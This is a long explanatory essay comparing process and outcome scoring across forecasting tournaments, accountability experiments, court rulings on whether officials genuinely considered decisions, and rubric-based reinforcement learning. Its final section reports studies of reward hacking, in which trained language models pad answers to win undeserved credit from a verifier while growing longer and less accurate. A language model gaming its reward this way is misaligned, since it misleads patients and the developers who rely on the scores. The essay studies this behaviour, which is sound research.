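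The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, whereas most criteria that check whether an element is present reward padding. Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 75% can expect 0.375 by saying so and 0.5 by claiming certainty.

**Process scoring.** These forecasters learned that the quality of their reasoning would count and that bad luck on a question would not hurt them. Half of their score came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in the three previous seasons:

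- how many forecasts they made per question
- how many links they put in their explanations
- how many news stories they opened on the site
- how many explanations they submitted as their best work.

The researchers described this method in general terms but did not disclose the exact measures, which made them harder to game. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well it applied the course. On average, about 11 of them rated each explanation, without knowing who had written it.

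**Hybrid scoring.** Accuracy and process counted equally, and forecasters received both kinds of score.

| | Outcome | Hybrid | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.330 |
| Same score as always giving the right answer a probability of | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| Share of readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

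The second row converts the Brier scores for a question with two possible answers. The difference between 63% and 59% is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The gap was smaller between individuals, and it disappeared when the researchers measured absolute error instead of squared error. Individual forecasters under hybrid scoring were as accurate as those under outcome scoring.

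Forecasters who received no scores or feedback did much worse, with a Brier score of 0.411 for their averaged forecasts. This is only weak evidence that process scoring is better than no scoring, because the unscored forecasters also joined by a different route and had no training.

On questions early in the season, individuals under process scoring were about as accurate as those under outcome scoring, and the gap opened on later questions. Chang and colleagues had thought that process scoring might help at first, by keeping people to tested methods, and hurt later, by discouraging trial and error, but the early benefit did not appear.

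Differences in feedback may explain the later gap more simply than discouraged experimentation does. Outcome-scored forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month, while process-scored forecasters learned how each question turned out but did not get their Brier scores until the season ended. The researchers changed the feedback along with the reward, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Organisations that score only process usually withhold both accuracy scores and rewards for accuracy, so the combined effect is still relevant to them.

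Another possible problem is in the feedback letter for the process group, reprinted in the study's *Appendix*. The first sentence tells forecasters that the judges will score the accuracy of their forecasts, but the rest describes process scoring. If the forecasters received the letter in that form, some may have misunderstood what they were being scored on, which would have made the groups more alike.

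### Whether the process group was ticking boxes

When forecasters submitted a prediction, they could tick which of the course's ten concepts they had used, and they ticked 1.6 on average. People who ticked more concepts forecast better, and the relation was about as strong in the process group as in the others. Chang and colleagues reasoned that ticking as an empty ritual would have no relation to accuracy.

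This is some evidence against wholesale box-ticking, although conscientious people may both tick more boxes and forecast better even if the concepts don't help them. Some empty box-ticking did occur. The researchers discarded explanations that contained only text from a pull-down menu, and one forecaster had submitted about 60% of those.

However, among forecasters who ticked the same number of concepts, those under process scoring were less accurate than those under outcome scoring. The researchers estimated that a process-scored forecaster would have needed to tick two or three more concepts per explanation to close the gap, which is more than the average forecaster ticked in total.

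The ratings followed a similar pattern. Raters found the process group's explanations more useful than the outcome group's, by 0.17 points on average. The process group had written longer explanations, which raters could see, and ticked more concepts, which they could not. Nearly all of the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these two differences.

Across all the forecasters, people whose explanations were rated more useful also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.27), so a manager could have used the ratings, cautiously, to pick out better forecasters. But using them to choose between the two systems would have meant picking process scoring, which produced the higher-rated explanations and the less accurate forecasts.

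Process scoring did help colleagues learn from each other, which organisations want. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading an explanation from the process group than one from the outcome group. Of these changes, 85% made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the benefit per change was about the same for both groups' explanations. Every 100 readings of process-group explanations led to about nine improved forecasts, compared with seven for the outcome group. The process group's own forecasts were a little less accurate, but its longer explanations did help readers.

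### Tasks where explaining oneself helps

The laboratory and tournament results may differ partly because the tasks were different. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgement only when the task was fairly simple.

In the first of their three experiments, 131 students learned to predict how popular mobile phones were among elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Students made 120 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. The process group expected to be interviewed about how they had made their predictions, and the outcome group expected to be scored on accuracy.

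For half of the students, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. For the others, a feature's effect depended on which other features the phone had. Adding the least important feature to a phone with no features raised its popularity from 1 to 4.3, but adding it to a phone that already had the most important one lowered it from 7 to 6.3. *Contingencies*, the De Langhe thesis that contains these experiments, calls the first task elemental and the second configural.

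The process group made smaller errors on the elemental task, and the two groups did equally well on the configural one. A second experiment with 87 students gave the same result. On the elemental task, the average error was 2.46 for the process group and 2.73 for the outcome group. Students who had scored lower on a test of analytical reasoning got most of the benefit, and higher scorers did equally well under either kind of accountability.

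De Langhe and colleagues attribute this to how people learn. People who expect to justify a judgement tend to work out a rule for each feature and add up the effects, which works when the effects do add up. When features interact, as in configural tasks, people do better by remembering similar cases, and preparing an explanation doesn't help with that. Political events probably involve many such interactions, which could explain why process accountability did no better than outcome accountability in the tournament. The interactions don't explain why it did worse, since the two did about equally well on the configural task in the laboratory. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock summarise de Langhe's experiments as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks, which overstates the results.

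Later experiments cast some doubt on the benefit for simple tasks. Researchers in Berlin had participants estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to justify a few of their judgements in enough detail for another person to reproduce them. This did not change their accuracy, and a similar experiment with an elemental task found no benefit either. However, the comparison groups in Berlin were not accountable for anything, whereas de Langhe's were accountable for their accuracy. Perhaps explaining one's judgements does little to improve them, and the students in the phone experiments differed because expecting to be scored on accuracy made some of them worse.

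In a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, participants used students' grades in three courses to guess whether the students had graduated with honours. The experimenters gave participants a simple rule and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Those with an incentive to be accurate were more likely to abandon the rule in search of something better, and their guesses were less accurate.

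In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people learn to predict uncertain results from several clues. Process accountability led people to follow the prescribed rules too closely, and outcome accountability led them to stray too far from them. Group norms could reduce either error. Which kind of accountability worked better depended on those norms, the quality of the rules and how much chance affected the results.

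A forecaster who faithfully follows a bad rule isn't necessarily box-ticking, because they may have done every step and let each one influence the answer. The record would then be accurate, and the reasoning it describes would have caused the mistake. Checking whether people deliberated could not reveal this fault, which shows up only when someone compares the answers with what happened.

Tournament forecasters had little reason to stick to bad rules, since the researchers had built the course from methods that had improved accuracy in earlier seasons. But in the season studied, untrained forecasters under outcome scoring (0.269) did as well as trained ones (0.277). If the course added little accuracy that year, rewarding people for applying it could not add much either.

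### When results arrive in time

When results arrive within months and in large numbers, the tournament's findings support scoring forecasters on those results while still requiring an explanation. Individuals under hybrid scoring were as accurate as those under outcome scoring, and their explanations changed readers' minds almost as often as the process group's did. The researchers tested only an equal weighting of process and outcome, so they don't know whether a different balance would have done better.

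Reviewers at intelligence agencies don't check whether judgements came true, but the agencies could do so for some of their work. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that critics blame the agencies for false alarms after one failure and for missed threats after the next, which rewards "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". They propose measures of accuracy that both political parties would trust. One analyst might make too few checkable forecasts in a year for a meaningful score, but an office of thirty analysts could make hundreds.

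Scoring judgements for accuracy doesn't always improve them. In experiments for Chang's doctoral thesis, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on very random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

The town with the flood wall could score its engineer's forecasts of next year's repair costs, but an engineer who predicts repairs well may still have reasoned badly about how high to build the wall. Every question in the tournament closed within ten months, so the results provide no evidence about whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

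The tournament also leaves open whether a process rubric is useful when nothing else is available. The process group lost to people with accuracy scores, but a town that can't score its wall doesn't have that option. However, the researchers chose the tournament rubric's criteria by checking three years of forecasts to see which habits went with accuracy. The town has no such record, so it can't tell which items on its list go with walls that hold.

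## Courts that must decide whether a decision maker truly considered something

Judges often assess the process because the law doesn't let them rule on the result, whereas reviewers of the flood wall do so because they can't yet know the result. In judicial review, where someone asks a court to overturn an official's decision, judges usually leave the merits to the official and rule only on whether the official decided lawfully. The law often requires officials to consider something, so judges may have to work out whether they did. Unlike someone marking a finished intelligence paper, judges have an opposing lawyer looking for flaws in the government's case, and the government sometimes has to hand over its emails and drafts.

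### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

Australia's immigration minister can personally cancel a foreigner's visa without warning, on character grounds, if satisfied that this is in the national interest. In 2016 the minister used this power against two men with past links to motorcycle gangs. Taulahi had come from Tonga at 12 and ran an earthmoving business with about 20 employees. Carrascalao had come from East Timor at seven and had lived in Australia for 41 years. Both won in court, but the minister cancelled their visas again that evening, while they were still in detention.

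| 14 December 2016 | |
|---|---|
| 4:15 pm | Court sets aside both cancellations and orders the men's immediate release |
| 7:37 pm | Department emails the Carrascalao file, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7:43 pm | Department emails the Taulahi file, about 330 pages |
| 8:08 pm | Department sends corrected Carrascalao documents |
| 8:18 pm | Minister cancels Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | Minister cancels Carrascalao's visa |

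In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), two men sued the minister for a second time. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia asked whether he had given the cases "proper, genuine and realistic consideration", a phrase from a 1987 judgment. They took this to mean an "active intellectual process". The men had to prove its absence, and the judges said they would not lightly find this without clear evidence.

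The judges calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases, after allowing five minutes for printing. They didn't expect him to read all 700 pages, because a minister may rely on accurate summaries. But he had to read at least the department's two submissions and the two statements of reasons, and decide whether to look at the attachments. The submissions and statements came to 41 pages, which would take over an hour just to read at 400 words a page and 250 words a minute.

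Other evidence supported the inference:

- **Pressure.** The minister had to sign quickly or the men would go free. Two weeks earlier his chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent their release.
- **Drafts.** An official had told colleagues not to show the minister any drafts of the submissions, so he could not have started early.
- **Wording.** The department wrote the reasons, and the minister signed them without changing a word. They stated over and over that he had "noted", "considered" or "had regard to" something.
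- **Silence.** Neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence about how he had spent the time.

The judges expected each "noted" or "considered" to reflect a thought the minister had actually had, and he had not had time for so many. The phrases meant to prove consideration therefore made it less plausible. The judges accepted that the minister may have sincerely believed he had considered everything, so they were not accusing him of deliberately falsifying the record.

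The emails also suggest that nothing in the file could have saved Taulahi. The day before the first ruling, an official told the prison holding him that the department was likely to "take immediate action to re-cancel his visa" if he won. Another email, however, allowed for the minister not signing. The judges used the emails to show that the minister was in a hurry, and did not decide whether he had already made up his mind.

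The judges also rejected several of the men's other complaints, a result that the barrister Donnelly (2018) calls illogical in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*. They found that the minister had not properly considered the case as a whole, but declined to find that he had paid mere lip service to a short bundle from Carrascalao's solicitor. This can be defended, since someone can read three pages carefully and still not weigh a whole file, and Carrascalao had the burden of proof. Donnelly's criticism is stronger on another point. The men argued that the minister had never considered whether it was in the national interest to act without hearing from them. The judges answered that he had written in his statement of reasons that it was, although they had just refused to accept other assurances in that document as proof.

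Comparing the time spent on a decision to the size of the file only catches extreme haste. If the minister had kept the papers overnight and signed the same reasons the next morning, the men could not have made this argument.

### Five words about the danger of death

Five years later Australia's highest court, the High Court, took a more cautious line in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). The plaintiff was a citizen of South Sudan who had arrived on a humanitarian visa in 2006. In 2017 he received a 12-month prison sentence for two assaults, and the law then required the minister to cancel his visa. He asked for it back, writing that he would be tortured and killed in South Sudan.

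The official who refused did not decide whether Australia owed him protection from being sent there. The official's reasons were that the man could apply for a different visa, a protection visa, and that someone would fully assess the danger then.

Five of the seven judges upheld the refusal. The official had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the man had written, but could leave the question of protection to the other procedure, which Parliament had created for that purpose. According to Aisles' *Plaintiff Seeks Revocation of Decision to Cancel Visa*, a digest of the case, the court also endorsed an earlier warning that labels such as "active intellectual process" can become "a kind of general warrant" for judges to examine the merits of any decision. The worry is reasonable, because a judge who thinks an official gave a fact too little weight can easily conclude that the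 official did not "really" consider it.

Two judges dissented, partly because the official had written so little about the danger. *Justice deferred* (Honnery, 2022) quotes Justice Edelman's observation that the reasons contained fewer words about hardship than about how long the man had been a meat worker. The official's only response to the man's fear of death was that he would face "hardship arising from tribal conflicts". Justice Gleeson thought the word "hardship" bore no relation to what the man had written and might have come from a template.

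The comparison shows which parts of the reasons were specific to him. The official engaged with his employment history in some detail but barely engaged with his strongest argument. A word count is still crude evidence, since one sentence can settle an important question and a long passage can be padding.

The outcome of his later application for a protection visa makes the deferral look worse. The officials who handled that application accepted that he faced a real chance of being kidnapped and possibly killed, but refused him because of his offences. The first official could have weighed the danger against the offences but put it off, and by the time others had assessed the danger, the law no longer let it change the outcome. Honnery counts at least 215 people since 2015 who applied for protection visas after failing to get a cancelled visa back. According to the department's own logs,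 none of them received one.

### Due regard in England

In English law, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty doesn't require them to achieve any of these, so a minister who has considered a policy's effect on disabled people may adopt it even if it harms them.

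The best-known statement of what true consideration involves comes from a case about post offices, under an earlier law on disability. Judy Brown, a disabled pensioner from Hastings, challenged the government's plan to close 2,500 branches. BBC News' *Post office closures 'unlawful'* reports her lawyer's argument that closures meant longer queues, and she found it hard to stand for long. She lost, but the judges set out principles that courts have used ever since, which are listed in the case summary *Brown, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*. An authority must think about the duty before and while it makes the decision, "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". Box-ticking does not satisfy the duty. An authority need not mention the duty, but doing so "reduces the scope for argument", and keeping records is good practice.

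Much of this defines deliberation well. Having an open mind means that something could still change it, and the requirement to think before deciding rules out reasons produced afterwards. But the judges couldn't observe an open mind any more than an intelligence reviewer can, and the last two pieces of advice are about paperwork.

The Court of Appeal applied the principles in 2013 in *Bracking*, a case about the Independent Living Fund. The fund paid around 18,000 severely disabled people, typically £450 to £500 a week, mostly for personal assistants who enabled them to live at home, study or work. In December 2012 the Minister for Disabled People decided to close it and pass the money to local and devolved governments. Five users challenged the decision in court.

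In *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, all three judges found no evidence that anyone had drawn the minister's attention to what the law required of her. They disagreed about whether she had understood the effect on people who relied on the Independent Living Fund. Two thought her papers played down what users had said in the consultation, including that many might have to leave their homes. According to the case summary, officials must not merely tell a minister what she wants to hear. The third judge, Lord Justice Elias, agreed that the analysis was "somewhat anodyne" but was prepared to infer that she knew the effect, because her job was to understand disabled people's lives and she had met many of the groups affected.

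His colleagues required written evidence, but he was willing to rely on common sense. If he was right, the minister had weighed the consequences even though the papers didn't show it, just as the doctors had done things they left out of their notes.

The court quashed the decision, and a new minister started again. *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors, R (on the application of)* (2014) is the High Court of Justice's judgment on his decision, and the two cases together come close to an experiment.

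| | First decision (December 2012) | Second decision (March 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| The legal duty | No evidence that the minister knew its terms | Officials set out each part of it |
| What users feared | A summary that played it down | Direct quotations, such as "I am going to be a prisoner in my own home" |
| Drafts | Little to show what she had taken in | Two submissions a week apart, the second blunter about cuts, with notes in the margin |
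| Minister's questions | Little evidence | Asked whether the money could be reserved for the fund's users |
| Court's ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Decision | Close the fund | Close the fund |

Before the second decision, officials reread the consultation responses, and the senior civil servant in charge chose samples that, in her words, "pulled no punches". They considered studying 15 to 20 users' cases in detail, but dropped the idea because it would take three to four months and produce only hypothetical answers. The users' lawyers argued that the new minister knew no more about the likely effects than his predecessor had. Mrs Justice Andrews disagreed and found that he was "by no means passive". The fund closed in June 2015, three months later than first planned.

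The margin notes came from the minister's office. One, next to a passage about users whose ability to live independently was at risk, reads "Mike, this is a key consideration for you". Another recalls concerns about day centres that he had already raised. The note about day centres is better evidence that he considered the issues, because it refers to something he had thought. The other shows only what his staff wanted him to notice, and they wrote it weeks after a court had faulted the previous minister for overlooking such things. His question about reserving the money is stronger evidence still, since it suggests he was looking for a way to limit the harm, although the government did not reserve it.

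### A contrived reason in the United States

American courts review a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, a rule that dates from a 1943 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Chenery*. The rule stops government lawyers from defending the decision with better reasons they thought of later, but it doesn't catch reasons that officials made up after settling on the decision and before announcing it. To catch those, judges would have to look behind the agency's official record, and since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) they have generally refused to question officials about their thinking without a strong showing of bad faith.

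In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census seemed contrived. The secretary, Wilbur Ross, had announced the question in March 2018, saying that the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had warned that the question would make some households less likely to respond, and thought it could get better data from existing government records.

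Ross's memo would have scored well on a process rubric. In it, he considered three options from the Bureau, chose a fourth that combined two of them, and discussed the risk to response rates. Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues found the choice reasonable on the evidence before Ross. Roberts then joined the other four justices in sending the decision back, because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

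The evidence came mostly from emails and testimony outside the original record. Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. An aide who didn't know why Ross wanted the question saw it as part of the job to find the best rationale. The aide sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, and both declined. Ross then spoke to the attorney general, and the Justice Department requested the question in a letter that drew heavily on suggestions from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department refused to meet.

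The department's refusal to meet about a better source of data suggested that it didn't need the data for the purpose it had given, since someone who needs data usually wants to hear about better sources. The refusal comes close to a test of whether the stated reason mattered to the decision. The timing also mattered, because the reason came months after the goal.

Roberts kept the ruling narrow. Officials may take office with a policy in mind, ask other agencies for support and have staff look for a legal basis, and a court may not reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones. But he would not accept a sole stated reason that didn't match the record. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation, and he expected opponents of other policies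 to look for pretexts too. The administration dropped the citizenship question within weeks, so the courts never decided whether a better-documented reason would have passed.

### Whether review teaches officials to write better paperwork

The usual objection to judging deliberation from documents is that officials learn what persuaded the last judge and put it in the next file, much as doctors worried about malpractice write notes with a lawsuit in mind. They can also learn what to leave out. Ross's staff lost partly because of their emails, and a careful official could learn from the case to talk by phone instead.

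English law gives public authorities good reason to record their deliberations. In *Bracking*, Lord Justice McCombe said that public authorities carry a heavy burden in ensuring that they have evidence that they did their duty. Legal Action Group's *R (JL) v Islington LBC* describes how a council lost a 2009 case over an autistic child's support because it had no audit trail showing a proper approach. In Australia, by contrast, the challenger has to prove that the official did not consider something, so sparse records are less of a legal risk for the government.

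In the second case over the Independent Living Fund, Mrs Justice Andrews quoted earlier rulings that the courts are not judging a "drafting competition" and that an authority does not fail merely because its analysis left out some piece of evidence. Judges are also wary of campaigners who use the equality duty to attack a policy they dislike. Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* quotes Lord Justice Laws's complaint that a list of matters left unconsidered was "all but an assault on the outcome". But a bland equality analysis satisfies judges more easily when they read it less closely.

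The second closure of the Independent Living Fund fits the objection well, since the court saw a fuller file and the users got the same result. It also fits a more charitable account, in which the second minister deliberated and disagreed with the users. That minister read what users had written in their own words, which the first may never have seen. We can't tell from the judgment which account is right. Margin notes will be weaker evidence in future cases, because every private office can now read how much they helped.

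Researchers have mostly studied what happens after a court sends a decision back. If officials only rewrote their reasons, nearly everyone who won in court would lose the second time. Robin Creyke and John McMillan asked Australian federal agencies about such cases and reported in 2004 that about 60% of the applicants eventually got a favourable decision. In the United States, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in 1990 that challengers won major changes in about 40% of the cases that appeal courts had returned to agencies. Some may have succeeded because their circumstances had changed or the agency had lost interest, but the figures are too high for reconsideration to usually be a formality. These averages don't describe every case, and Taulahi and Carrascalao got a fresh decision about four hours after their first court victory.

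Most people never sue, so it matters more whether judicial review improves ordinary decisions. In a 2004 book, Simon Halliday examined three local councils that had often faced judicial review over their treatment of homeless people. He found that their officers still made many unlawful decisions, sometimes out of ignorance and sometimes on gut feeling about an applicant. But in 2010, Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kerman Calvo found that English and Welsh councils that faced more legal challenges tended to improve afterwards on official performance measures. Those measures relied partly on inspectors and reported indicators, so a council could also have improved on them by documenting its work better.

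None of these studies compared what officials wrote with how they had reached the decision, as Berdahl's observers did for doctors. That would require an observer in the minister's office, and the court in *Carrascalao* came as close as it did only because the emails were timestamped.

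## Language models trained against written rubrics

A language model trained against a written rubric gets feedback much faster than an official, who may need years of court cases to learn which phrases satisfy a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a model made five passes through about 12,500 medical questions, answering each one sixteen times per pass. A second model marked every answer against a list of criteria, for a total of about a million marked answers in a day and a half.

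Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its better-scoring answers more likely. It works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the solution or by running tests on code. No program can check advice on whether to have an operation, so rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a second language model, called a verifier, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a written list.

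### One round of training

A round of training has four steps:

1. The model in training receives a prompt, such as a patient's question, and writes a group of answers, often sixteen. It doesn't see the rubric.
2. The verifier reads each answer alongside the criteria for that prompt and says yes or no to each one. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable.
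3. A formula turns the verifier's decisions into a score from 0 to 1.
4. The training program compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the others less likely.

The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give is

R = [Σ w·g (over criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (over criteria with w < 0)] ÷ Σ |w| (over all criteria)

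Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as holding and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for including what the rubric rewards and for avoiding what it penalises.

Suppose a patient with a worn knee asks whether to have it replaced. One answer lists physiotherapy and injections with a risk for each and ends with advice to see a doctor, but it wrongly says that an artificial knee lasts only three years. A more careful answer lists the same two alternatives and then focuses on the one that suits this patient, but it gives no risks or caveat.

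| Criterion | Weight | Padded answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two alternatives | 3 | Yes: 3 points | Yes: 3 points |
| States a risk for each | 3 | Yes: 3 points | No: 0 points |
| Adds a caveat | 2 | Yes: 2 points | No: 0 points |
| Contains a false claim | −2 | Yes: 0 points | No: 2 points |
| **Score** | | **8 ÷ 10 = 0.8** | **5 ÷ 10 = 0.5** |

If the group contained only these two answers, the average score would be 0.65. The usual training method subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here 0.15, so the padded answer gets +1 and the careful one −1. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would have produced the same +1 and −1, so even a tiny advantage from padding can steer the training.

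The careful answer left out criteria worth 5 points, so it would score higher only if the penalty for the false claim were more than 5 points, or over 38% of the total weight. Some developers instead subtract penalties and divide by the positive weights alone. The padded answer still scores higher under that method, with 0.75 against 0.375 for the careful answer.

The padded answer would also keep its 3 points for naming alternatives if they had no bearing on its recommendation.

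### Evidence that rubrics improve models

Rubric training has improved models in several experiments. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model (7 billion parameters) on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. A stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. When the researchers added up the criteria, they gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

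They compared this with a simpler reward, in which a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric-trained models made relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

The smaller gain is more reassuring because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, so padding can't raise the score. The HealthBench result is less secure because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with stronger judges on only 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones.

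In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on others.

| What the reward came from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
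| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Most of the benefit depended on someone knowing what a good answer looked like, since a rubric written without a reference answer barely beat a plain comparison with a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Process rubrics are often general lists too, because an agency that wants to score every memo needs criteria that fit them all.

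### Credit that answers had not earned

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a rising score reflects better answers. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or scientific questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring the answers. A panel of three leading models from different companies then scored the same answers against the same criteria, but its scores were not used in training.

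Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of that newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

Exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the verifier has started to credit four criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 2, and all three judges reject the credit for one of the 3s and one of the 2s. The exploitation rate is then 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. Counting only new credits leaves out mistakes the verifier was already making, so the measure reflects what the model learns in training. It is also conservative, because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three judges reject it.

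| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |
| HealthBench score at the end of medical training (0.214 at the start) | 0.277 | 0.316 |

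By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, the panel judged about two-thirds of the model's newly gained credit to be undeserved. The verifier's scores rose throughout. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the weak-verifier run peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then declined, but it still finished well above its starting score. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation, so the effect isn't confined to the smallest model.

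The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. All three could occur with the criterion "states a risk for each" in the knee example.

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the verifier accepts some of them. The answer gives a risk for injections but none for physiotherapy.
- **Treating the implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer says injections "aren't for everyone", and the verifier infers a risk that the answer never names.
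- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that every treatment has its drawbacks, which is on the right topic but isn't the specific claim the criterion asks for.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, with the different kinds in nearly the same proportions. In a subgroup of the second kind, 16.6% of all cases, the verifier gave credit to an answer that made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. This subgroup is especially relevant to scoring deliberation, because a criterion like "rejects the alternative and explains why" is prone to this error.

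The panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy against human experts' pass and fail marks, roughly in line with how well human experts agree with one another. The strong verifier also scored about 80, so some of the 15 to 21% attributed to exploitation under it may instead be disagreement between equally good markers.

Weak verifiers remain in use because they are cheaper. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to mark every training answer because their stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word.

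Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger judges. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. The gap between the likelihoods with and without the criteria shrinks as the model learns to meet them unprompted. When the gap stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving too, and the two were closely correlated in every run (0.91 to 0.97).

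The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the criteria and 0.25 when it did not. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the criteria in the prompt above 0.38. A model that can read the rubric can therefore satisfy most of it without training, much as a doctor with a billing template can produce a complete note.

### Answers that score higher and read worse

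Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. A better verifier solves only part of this problem, because reward hacking can happen even when the verifier applies every criterion correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained using the strong verifier on 500 prompts. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

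| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. Presence criteria, such as listing three symptoms, held 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, such as making no false statements, held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

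Longer answers also contained more false claims. This seems to be mostly because they made more claims overall, since the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many presence criteria an answer met. A patient reading a longer answer would still see more errors that they might act on.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train another model on a more balanced rubric. They also ran each training set-up only once. The judges without a rubric weren't entirely neutral, because their instructions described the trained model's weakness rather closely: an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong should score below a shorter, accurate one.

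*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result with different models and judges. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness was its score on other criteria, agreed on by physicians and kept out of training, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The answer failed one of the physicians' criteria for this case, that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text.

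The researchers could predict the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, making one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
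| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

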